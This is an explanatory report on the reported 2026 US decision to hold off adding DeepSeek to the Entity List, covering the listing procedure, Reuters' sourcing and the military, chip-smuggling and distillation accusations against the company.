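# The reported US decision to hold off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List

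## DeepSeek, the Entity List and how companies are added to it

In June 2026 Reuters reported that a US government committee had approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the Commerce Department had not published the listing. The Entity List is the department's list of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, says the committee made its decision in 2025. More than 100 other companies were also waiting to be listed, and the Trump administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. DeepSeek was still not on the list in early December 2026. The latest additions, which the government published on 25 November, were seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A blog's summary of the rule, Bot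 Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), does not list DeepSeek among them.

DeepSeek develops large language models in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that Liang had co-founded, and controlled both. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and its low cost startled American technology companies and their investors. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The V4 series followed in April 2026, according to *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha. The Entity List governs what suppliers may send to a listed party, so a listing would affect what DeepSeek can buy, above all chips and servers, but would not stop people from downloading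 any of these models.

### The legal standard

Press reports often call the list a trade blacklist, as *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) did in November. Strictly, it is a licensing requirement, though licences are usually refused. The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. A later rule widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). The bureau's main authority now comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

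The Entity List rules are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 744.11 sets the standard for adding a party, section 744.16 covers the effect of a listing, Supplement No. 4 contains the list, and Supplement No. 5 sets out the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, the official text of section 744.11, requires the government to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

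That is a low bar by the standards of a court. A well-founded prediction is enough, and the government does not have to show that the company broke any law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, that American goods need not be involved either. A company can also qualify through circumstances outside its control, for example when its own government prevents American officials from carrying out an end-use check, an inspection to establish where exported goods went and who is using them. The one firm exclusion is that BIS cannot use section 744.11 against a US person.

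The section gives five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the military of a government that the State Department has designated as a supporter of terrorism;
- making, servicing or transferring conventional weapons against US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check;
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

The examples do not mention AI or helping to modernise China's armed forces, but they are only illustrative, and in practice BIS relies on the general standard. In September 2025, it added 32 entries, 23 of them under China, in *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It cited support for "China's military modernization" as one reason for listing a group of companies around the chip designer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. For four companies with the name NetForward,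 it cited only a risk that they would circumvent controls and divert goods to listed parties. The committee had already listed an AI developer, Zhipu, in a rule published that January (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), so DeepSeek's line of business would not have prevented its listing.

### What an entry contains

Supplement No. 4 is a long table arranged by country. Each entry gives the party's name, aliases and addresses, the licence requirement, the policy for reviewing applications and a citation to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For example, in a 2024 copy of the list from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the entry for Hanif Computer Zone in Ghazni City, Afghanistan, lists a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR, a presumption of denial as the review policy and a citation to a notice of 21 November 2011.

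Some entries are narrower and require a licence only for certain controlled goods. Exporters can almost never use licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let many exports go ahead without an application. BIS can also list an address without a name when several listed parties share it, and a licence requirement then applies to every company that uses that address.

An Entity List entry covers a company's branches and operating divisions, because they are legally the same entity. It does not automatically cover subsidiaries or sister companies with their own legal identity. A September 2025 rule would extend coverage to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed ones, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) extends the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027.

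The broadest and most common wording is "all items subject to the EAR". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, this includes any item in the United States, even in transit between two other countries, and any item of US origin, wherever it is. Some foreign-made goods also qualify, in either of two ways.

One way a product made abroad can fall under the EAR is through its American content. It generally does if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for a small group of heavily restricted countries that does not include China. Some products have no minimum. A single American chip in certain chipmaking machines can be enough, depending on where the machine is going and who will receive it.

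The other route, the foreign direct product rules, can cover a product with no American parts. An item made abroad, such as a processor made in Taiwan, can be subject to the EAR because its maker used specified American technology or software, or because the factory's essential equipment was produced using such technology. How far these rules extend depends partly on the buyer, and BIS extends them further for certain companies on the list by marking their entries with numbered footnotes. In September 2025 it gave Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology a footnote 4, citing their involvement in producing high-performance computing chips, including for AI. For an AI developer that wants foreign-made processors, such a footnote could matter about as much as the entry itself. Reuters did not report what licence terms or footnotes the committee chose for DeepSeek.

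Published information and software are mostly outside the EAR, apart from some encryption software. So are the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. If DeepSeek were listed, it could still download most open-source code from American developers and read their papers.

### From proposal to decision

The End-User Review Committee makes decisions about the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes representatives of the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* contains the committee's rules of procedure. The text appears to have been unchanged in August 2026, based on CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a commercial copy of the regulations.

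Any member agency can open a case by sending a proposal to the chairperson, who circulates it to the other agencies. Supplement No. 5 prescribes no form for the evidence file, but to meet the legal standard the file must contain facts specific enough to state and link them to a national security or foreign policy interest. When the committee approves an addition, it must name the section of the EAR it relies on. If that section leaves the licence requirement, review policy or any exceptions open, the committee sets those too.

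The procedure does not give the company notice or a chance to reply before the vote. The 2018 Act also exempts listings from the notice and public comment that federal agencies must normally provide before they issue a rule. Outsiders first learn the reasons for a listing from the published rule, which often states them in a sentence or two.

The committee must vote within 30 days after the chairperson first circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to postpone. Adding a party requires a majority vote, while removing one or modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote. A single department can therefore block a company's removal indefinitely, but cannot prevent an addition by voting no.

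An outvoted department can appeal first to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. The time limits come from Executive Order 12981, which governs disputes over export licences. If a vote produces no majority by the deadline, as in a two-two split, the matter moves up a level automatically. A department that objected to listing DeepSeek because of the effect on relations with China could therefore have appealed all the way to the President. According to Reuters' sources, however, the committee approved the companies and Commerce then did not publish the decisions.

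### Approved but not published

A final decision counts as clearance to publish from every member agency, including those that voted against it, and the usual interagency review of changes to the EAR does not apply. The chairperson passes the decision to BIS, which under Supplement No. 5 "shall be responsible for drafting the necessary changes". BIS then issues a rule in the Federal Register, where all changes to the list appear.

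A company faces no restriction from the Entity List until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds it by amending Supplement No. 4. Sections 744.11 and 744.16, in the version BIS had online in July 2026, apply the licence requirement to parties on the list, so a company can still buy from American suppliers as before even after a majority of the committee has voted to add it. BIS states in its FAQs that a listed company stays under the licence requirement until the committee has approved its removal request and a formal notice has appeared in the Federal Register.

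Section 744.11, section 744.16 and Supplement No. 5 set no deadline for publishing a listing, although they set a 30-day limit on the vote and time limits on appeals. The phrase "shall be responsible for drafting" could be read as a duty to publish, but without a deadline it is hard to say when BIS would be in breach. The text also gives the other departments no obvious remedy. An agency can appeal if it "is not satisfied with the outcome of the vote", but in a case like DeepSeek's, the departments that wanted the listing had won the vote. Whoever controls BIS can in effect hold up a listing that the committee has approved, without having to persuade a majority or take the dispute to the President.

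A company in this position still faces limits on what it can buy. Many advanced products need a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is. BIS can also notify individual exporters by letter that sales to a particular party need a licence, on the same "specific and articulable facts" standard as a listing. Supplement No. 5 lets the committee choose such a letter instead of a public entry. The letter binds only the firms that receive it. Reuters did not mention any such letters in connection with DeepSeek.

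### Licences and removal

Once a listing takes effect, suppliers must apply to BIS to sell to the company, and BIS reviews each application under the policy in the entry. The most common policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some entries are stricter, such as the "policy of denial" that BIS set in September 2025 for two Turkish companies it linked to Russian military procurement. Other entries include exceptions. BIS listed the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences over its connections to companies that support China's high-altitude balloon programme, but allowed case-by-case review for items that support US government-backed use of American land-imaging satellite data.

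A listed company can request removal by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare. BIS reviews the request internally before referring it to the committee, which then has 30 days to decide. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Removal requires a unanimous vote, and a company whose request is denied cannot use the EAR's ordinary administrative appeal. The licence requirement applies throughout the process. The committee also reviews the list regularly on its own initiative.

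The timing of publication therefore matters. The government can drop a case before publication by doing nothing, but removing a company afterwards requires every department on the committee to agree, unless a higher body or the President decides otherwise.

### An order before and after publication

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio has an order for cooling pumps from a data-centre company in Shanghai. The pumps are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive items, and normally go to China without a licence. Five months ago the End-User Review Committee voted to list the Shanghai company, with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR and a presumption of denial. BIS publishes the rule on a Wednesday, and it takes effect that day.

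On Tuesday the manufacturer checks its customer against the government's combined screening list, finds no match and ships the pumps. The sale is lawful as long as the manufacturer knows of no other problem, such as a weapons programme that would use the pumps. The committee's vote does not change this, and the manufacturer probably does not know about it.

On Thursday the same check produces a match. The manufacturer now needs a licence to ship the pumps, cannot rely on an exception and should expect a refusal. If it ships anyway, it risks civil or criminal penalties. Any pumps still in the Ohio warehouse have to stay there, even if the customer has paid for them. Those already on their way may be able to continue, because BIS often includes a grace period for goods in transit. Under its September 2025 rule, which took effect on 12 September, shipments en route that day could go ahead if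 they arrived by 14 October. The rule did not appear in the printed Federal Register until 16 September, so exporters have to check the effective date, not the publication date.

Other dealings with the Shanghai company would turn out differently:

| Transaction | Tuesday | Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling the pumps through a distributor in Singapore, with the Shanghai company as end user | No licence needed | Licence needed |
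| Selling an advanced chip that already needs a licence for China | Licence needed because of the chip | Licence needed because of the chip and the buyer |
| Shipping pumps made in Malaysia, with controlled American parts worth 15 percent of their value | Usually outside the EAR | Usually outside the EAR, though a footnote on the entry can widen the rules for some products |
| Selling the pumps to a separately incorporated subsidiary for its own use | No licence needed | No licence needed while the ownership rule is suspended, but BIS urges extra checks that the goods will not go on to the parent |
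| Buying goods from the Shanghai company | Allowed under the EAR | Still allowed, but BIS advises caution |

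## The June 2026 report on DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies

The account of the committee's vote on DeepSeek comes from an article by Karen Freifeld of Reuters, published on 16 June 2026. Freifeld relied on two unnamed people for the main claims and a third for details about other groups of companies. For a claim about a senior official, Freifeld cited one of the two main sources and an unstated number of "other people familiar with the matter". The article also quotes two named experts: Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official. Both commented on the lack of new listings, which anyone can check in the Federal Register, but Freifeld did not quote either of them as confirming that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek.

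Other outlets soon carried the news, but most reprinted or rewrote the same Reuters article, so they do not corroborate it. The Malay Mail, a Malaysian newspaper, ran it on 18 June under a new headline, *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, and added a bulleted summary.

### Approval, delay and Jeffrey Kessler

The best-supported claim is that the committee approved companies for the Entity List and Commerce did not publish the listings. Reuters attributes this to both of its main sources. It gives no source in the sentence that dates the approval of DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT to 2025, but it cites the same two people in the article's opening sentence, which names both companies.

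Reuters did not describe the jobs of these two people, so it is unclear whether they took part in the committee's work or heard about it from someone who did. It also did not give the date or result of the vote. Adding a company requires only a majority, so one or more departments may have voted against listing DeepSeek.

The reason for the delay is less certain than the delay itself. Reuters writes in its opening sentence that the US held off "as the Trump administration tries to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing". That could be what the two sources said or Reuters' own description of the background. Reuters later reports more directly that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, had sought since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese parties because he feared escalating tensions between the two countries. It attributes this to one of its two main sources and the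 "other people familiar with the matter".

This is the only claim in the article that connects the delay to a particular official. It fits the procedure well, since the head of BIS can hold back a listing without overturning the vote. But it describes a general attitude to Chinese companies, and Reuters did not report that Kessler made a separate decision about DeepSeek, or whether anyone had told Kessler to wait.

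The missing date of the vote also makes it harder to tell when the delay began. BIS published a round of additions in October 2025 that included neither DeepSeek nor CXMT. If the committee had already approved them by then, the delay may have begun before the period in which Kessler was reportedly avoiding Chinese listings. If it voted in November or December, the two listings would have immediately been subject to that policy.

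### The groups of companies

Reuters gave several figures for the companies that might have gone on the list, but the companies had not all reached the same stage.

| Companies | Number | Reported status | Who told Reuters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, CXMT and others | More than 100 besides the two named | Approved by the committee and awaiting publication | Two people |
| Companies in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI models | At least 75 | Had gone through the committee and were due for listing | One source |
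| Chinese suppliers to Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025 | "Multiple" | Due for listing, with no separate mention of a vote | One of the two main sources |
| Chinese sellers of restricted Nvidia chips to universities in China | "Dozens" | Identified as national security risks in 2025 | A third person |
| Chinese makers and sellers of drones and robot dogs for China's military | Not given | Selected as potential targets | The same third person |

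The 75 companies in chips and AI are probably part of the group of more than 100, because both figures describe companies that had already been through the committee. Adding the figures to get more than 175 might therefore count many companies twice. DeepSeek, an AI developer, and CXMT, a chipmaker, would fit into the smaller group.

It is unclear whether the drone suppliers are among the 100. Reuters' source said they were "slated" for the list, the same word the article uses for the 75, so the committee may have approved them as well. The Malay Mail's summary calls them "tagged but not listed", which could describe almost any stage before publication.

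Reuters did not report a vote on the sellers of Nvidia chips or the makers of military drones and robot dogs. Officials had picked out these companies, but the committee may never have approved them, so counting them as unpublished listings would be an assumption. The groups may also overlap, since a company that sells drones to the Chinese military could have supplied parts to Russia too.

Reuters wrote of "more than 100 other companies" but did not say that all of them were Chinese, although that claim appeared in many later headlines. It is also unclear how the sources counted. BIS usually counts entries, and the 29 it added in October 2025 covered 26 companies and three addresses. The article supports, at most, the claims that over 100 companies were awaiting publication and that, by one source's count, at least 75 chip and AI companies had passed through the committee.

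Most of these companies are probably much less famous than DeepSeek. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, a rewrite of the Reuters article, argues that the delay was greatest where the case for acting was strongest, because the companies that security agencies most wanted to restrict were also the ones whose listing would most provoke Beijing. This may be true of CXMT, which is important to China's plans to make its own memory chips, but it is less convincing for the drone suppliers. One of Reuters' sources thought that listing such little-known companies was even more important for American exporters, who might not know what kind of business they were dealing with. An exporter has probably heard of DeepSeek and can decide to be careful without a government notice.

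The drone suppliers also resemble companies that BIS had been routinely listing. In October 2025 it listed 15 companies under China after investigators found American electronics in drones that Houthi and Hamas militants had used. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), those companies had helped to buy some of the parts. If Reuters' source is right about the drones in Poland, the delay affected routine cases like these as well as a prominent AI developer.

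### The bureau's reply

BIS told Reuters in a short statement that it used "many policy and enforcement tools, including the Entity List", every day to combat "bad actors". It did not directly answer questions about why it had published no updates since 2025 and did not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. Reuters could not reach either company outside normal business hours.

The statement would be accurate whether or not BIS was holding listings back. The bureau can use the Entity List every day without adding anyone to it, by reviewing licence applications and penalising exporters who sell to companies already listed. It was doing the latter in 2026, when six of the seven export enforcement actions up to late June arose from Entity List violations, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, a CSIS analysis (Koren and Spicher, 2026).

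BIS did not say whether the committee had voted on DeepSeek, when any vote took place, or who was holding up publication. It also did not deny the report, but that is weak evidence for it, since agencies often refuse to discuss unannounced decisions. BIS would also have a practical reason to refuse here, because a company that knows it is about to be listed can stock up on American goods first.

China's government responded the next day, 17 June, also without confirming anything. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian told a press conference that China opposed the use of the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert who called the delay a positive signal for US-China relations, but only "if the reported move" was true.

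### The committee's reasons and the role of the White House

Reuters did not report why the committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but it included several accusations against the company as background. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain advanced chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that DeepSeek was using their models to improve its own. Reuters cited no one as saying that the committee had relied on these accusations.

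A published listing would have given at least a brief reason, but none has been made public for DeepSeek. The committee could have acted because of military work, chip smuggling or a wider concern about China's AI industry. Reuters did not say whether DeepSeek was one of the 75 chip and AI companies. If it was, the wider concern would fit, because the committee might have approved a large group for similar reasons.

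Some later coverage added a reason for the planned listing. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* says the listing was "for supporting China's military and intelligence operations". *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), published by TechRadar on 18 June, gives the same reason in its headline. The Tom's Hardware article also says that the committee recommended listing DeepSeek after the State Department official made the accusation. However, Reuters placed both events in 2025 without saying which came first, and the committee decides on listings rather than only recommending them.

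The Next Web states that the committee also weighed complaints about distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another. This is doubtful, because Reuters dates the committee's decision to 2025 and the complaints by Anthropic and OpenAI to 2026. The committee could, however, have had earlier information about the same conduct.

Tom's Hardware and TechRadar also said in their headlines that the White House had held back the listings. Freifeld's article does not mention the White House. It refers to the Trump administration, which includes the Commerce Department, and Kessler is the only official it connects with the delay. Someone in the White House may well have been involved in a decision that affected relations with China, but none of Reuters' sources reported an order from there, and BIS would not have needed one to delay publication.

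Tom's Hardware linked the delay to President Trump's three-day state visit to China. TechRadar's summary says the US did not list the companies ahead of Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, China's leader. The visit is a plausible reason for caution, but Reuters did not mention it.

*DeepSeek avoids US blacklist as Washington cracks down on more than 100 Chinese firms* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, has a headline that wrongly implies only DeepSeek avoided being listed. The article itself correctly reports that the US had postponed all of the listings.

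### The gap in additions

Reuters' account relies on unnamed sources for everything except the lack of new listings. Before the gap, the last additions took effect on 8 October 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day. Of the 29 entries, 19 were under China, nine under Turkey and one under the United Arab Emirates. Most concerned the supply of American goods to Iran or to armed groups it supports.

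BIS made one more change to the list that year. On 10 November it removed a Chinese company and its six aliases, according to PRIA's *US Removes Chinese Firm from Export Blacklist for Smoother Trade* (2025), an automated summary of the Federal Register notice. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, reports no additions or removals in the first half of 2026.

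Koren and Spicher calculated that BIS made additions to the Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it would have published about seven more rounds between October 2025 and Freifeld's article. They found that the gap in additions, which had lasted more than eight months by 26 June 2026, was the longest since 2008. Luck similarly told Reuters that it was the longest in more than a decade, but Luck works at the same think tank, so both statements may come from the same count.

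The pace of additions had already slowed before October. Miller & Chevalier counted 82 additions in March 2025, none from April to August, 32 in September and 29 in October. The policy that Reuters attributed to Kessler dates from late 2025, so it cannot have caused the whole slowdown.

Miller & Chevalier also cite heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown to explain why BIS communicated less with the public and processed licences more slowly. These could also have delayed listings, but they are not enough to explain eight months without any, because BIS issued other rules during the same period. In January 2026 it made licences for some advanced chips easier to obtain and relaxed controls on certain civilian drones, and in February it updated the rules on Cambodia. If BIS could draft and publish those rules, it could presumably have added companies whose listing the committee had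 already approved.

Reuters' explanation does not easily account for why additions stopped for every country. Kessler was reportedly reluctant to list Chinese parties, but that alone would not prevent BIS from listing a Turkish company that shipped aircraft parts to Iran. Ten of the 29 entries in October were outside China. BIS often puts companies from several countries into the same rule, so holding back the Chinese names could have delayed the others, though Reuters did not discuss this. The lack of additions also does not show on its own that the committee had approved anyone, because there would have been the same gap if the committee had stopped voting.

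The next additions on record were the seven companies in the November 2026 rule. *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the rule applied from 23 November, the day BIS filed it. If BIS added nobody between July and then, the gap lasted 411 days, nearly 14 months. None of the seven companies was listed under China, so the rule did not end the pause in listings there.

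### The unpublished listings since June

Bot Mutiny named seven companies from the November rule, and neither DeepSeek nor CXMT was among them. If Reuters' sources were right about the vote, both listings had gone unpublished for at least 11 months by early December 2026, since the committee must have approved them by the end of 2025. The Defense Department had designated CXMT as a Chinese military company under President Biden, but that designation is separate from the Entity List and does not control exports.

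One of Reuters' criticisms of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is now out of date. Freifeld wrote that BIS had neither enforced nor replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to American AI chips, and that this might have allowed Chinese companies abroad to obtain them. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. A year later, as Miller & Chevalier note, it reminded exporters that older licence requirements still covered advanced chips for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced new controls on overseas data centres and named the Entity List as one of the penalties BIS would consider for foreign parties that help to evade them.

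If BIS publishes a listing for DeepSeek, the notice may not show whether Reuters was right about the timing. The October 2025 rule says the committee "determined to add" each group of companies and gives its reasons, but not the dates of the votes.

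## What DeepSeek is accused of, and the evidence

Three accusations against DeepSeek bear on whether the US should restrict its access to American technology. A State Department official says it helps China's military and intelligence services. Officials and lawmakers say it obtained American chips in violation of export controls. American AI companies say it copied capabilities from their models. Most of the evidence is in government files or company records that outsiders cannot inspect, and DeepSeek has answered few of reporters' questions. A further complaint, that its app sends users' data to China, led to the order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies but has little to do with exports.

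### Support for the military and intelligence services

The military accusation comes mainly from one senior State Department official, who spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to NDTV's reprint of the article, *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official added that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and organisations tied to China's defence industry.

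The claim about procurement records should be the easiest of these to check, but Reuters could not independently verify it. The number of mentions also does not measure how much work, if any, DeepSeek did for the military. A PLA institute might name DeepSeek in a tender because it wants to hire the company, or because it wants another supplier to deliver a server that can run R1, which anyone can download. DeepSeek might never hear about such an order. Contracts with DeepSeek would be much better evidence, but Reuters did not report seeing any.

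The official told Reuters that DeepSeek's support went "above and beyond" open access to its models. Services to PLA research institutions would fit that description, but the article does not name an institution or describe a service, so readers have only the official's word for it. China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond to Reuters, which also reported no reply from DeepSeek about military work.

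The House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had already investigated DeepSeek. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, came out in April 2025, two months before the interview, and called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". Yet none of the report's four main findings is that DeepSeek worked for the military. Two concern chips and distillation, and a third is that DeepSeek's model manipulates its answers to match party propaganda, as Chinese law requires.

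The committee's remaining finding is that Americans' data reaches China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. NDTV identifies the company as China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications group, and reports that lawmakers relied on DeepSeek's own privacy statements. This is a reason to worry about users' privacy, but the military connection is indirect, since a company can use a telecommunications network without helping the army.

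The committee also obtained corporate filings, which it cited as evidence of "significant" ties to Chinese government interests. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) reports that lawmakers claimed DeepSeek and High-Flyer belong to an "integrated ecosystem" linked to hardware distributors with state ties and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. Filings can be good evidence of who a company's owners and partners are, but they are weaker evidence of what the company does for them.

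*The Select* (2025), a later newsletter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, comes closer to the official's accusation. It reports that DeepSeek's tools helped Chinese military research institutes generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models with potential uses in cyber warfare and surveillance. But the institutes could have done all of this with a downloaded copy, without the company's help.

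The committee's chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, raised the subject again in a January 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported that the letter drew on documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get better results from its H800 processors and had proposed offering DeepSeek to businesses as a product to run on Nvidia hardware.

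Such documents would be good evidence of Nvidia's relationship with DeepSeek, but they would not show what DeepSeek did for the PLA. According to Nellis's report, Moolenaar claimed that the military used the models later. Nvidia may have had no reason to expect this, and Reuters noted in June 2025 that US officials had not accused Nvidia of knowing about any military work by DeepSeek. There is better public evidence that China's military uses DeepSeek's models than that the company helps it do so.

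### Chips bought before and after the controls

At least some of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek has used appear to have been bought lawfully. It used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers after the US restricted its more powerful H100 in 2022. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the US tightened its rules in October 2023, which did not make earlier purchases unlawful.

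The State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips. Three other sources said DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed in a television interview. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100".

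Nvidia's answer is hard to reconcile with what Reuters' three sources said, but it is not conclusive. The company had a commercial interest in showing that its chips had not reached China unlawfully, and it might not know about chips that a middleman had bought and resold. The Reuters article describes no documents from the three sources, so neither account is easy to check.

The House committee found that DeepSeek's model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and that the company "reportedly" used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted" from export to China. In April 2025, the restricted chips included the H800, so a company could have had thousands of restricted chips without breaking any rule if it bought them before they were restricted. In its newsletter, the committee dropped these qualifications and stated that DeepSeek had acquired Nvidia processors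 through shell companies and third-party vendors.

The State Department official said DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, but declined to tell Reuters whether it had succeeded or to give details about the companies. DeepSeek did not answer questions about them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that, according to Reuters, local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

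The official also said DeepSeek was seeking to use American chips remotely, through data centres in Southeast Asia. According to NDTV, Chinese companies could legally rent such chips in unrestricted countries unless they were on a US trade blacklist or the chip exporter knew they were using the chips to help develop weapons of mass destruction. If the End-User Review Committee approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, as Reuters later reported, the delay in publishing it may have left DeepSeek free to rent chips this way.

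### The chips behind V4

Nvidia has always needed a licence to sell its next generation of chips, Blackwell, to China. In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays the report, which cited unnamed sources and said the chips reached China through countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell them. Grimm's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* covers Nvidia's sceptical response.

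A senior Trump administration official repeated the accusation on 23 February 2026. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes the official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The official would not say how the US knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

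At the time, the administration was also deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy some advanced chips legally. President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments had stalled over the conditions. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official declined to comment on how the Blackwell accusation would affect DeepSeek's chances of approval. An Entity List entry with a presumption of denial would have made approval unlikely.

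The official also expected DeepSeek to hide its use of American chips by removing technical traces of them and publicly crediting chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it promoted the model's compatibility with Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reported that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain altogether "by training on domestic Ascend chips".

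That appears to be a mistake. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that DeepSeek optimised V4 for inference (running the finished model to answer users) on Ascend chips. A developer can train a model on different hardware. The Council also points out that DeepSeek's technical report on V4 does not name the training chips, although its report on V3 did.

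In November 2026 the researcher Will DePue published technical evidence that supports part of the official's account. DePue could examine V4 without access to the company because DeepSeek releases its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* explains the test. A developer starts training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend on the chip that generates them and on certain settings. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the original values. DePue searched for the combination of chip and settings that could have produced those traces.

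V3 matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H800 and the H100. Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell. For the smaller version, V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out the only alternative identified in the analysis, specially configured AMD hardware. For the larger V4-Pro, DePue considered AMD hardware very unlikely. AMD's hardware is also restricted from export to China, so it would not have been a lawful substitute.

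DePue applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. The matches were also much too strong to be coincidences. In a search of this size, the strongest match expected by chance is about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from random variation. The weakest individual result DePue reported for the Blackwell models was 20 sigma.

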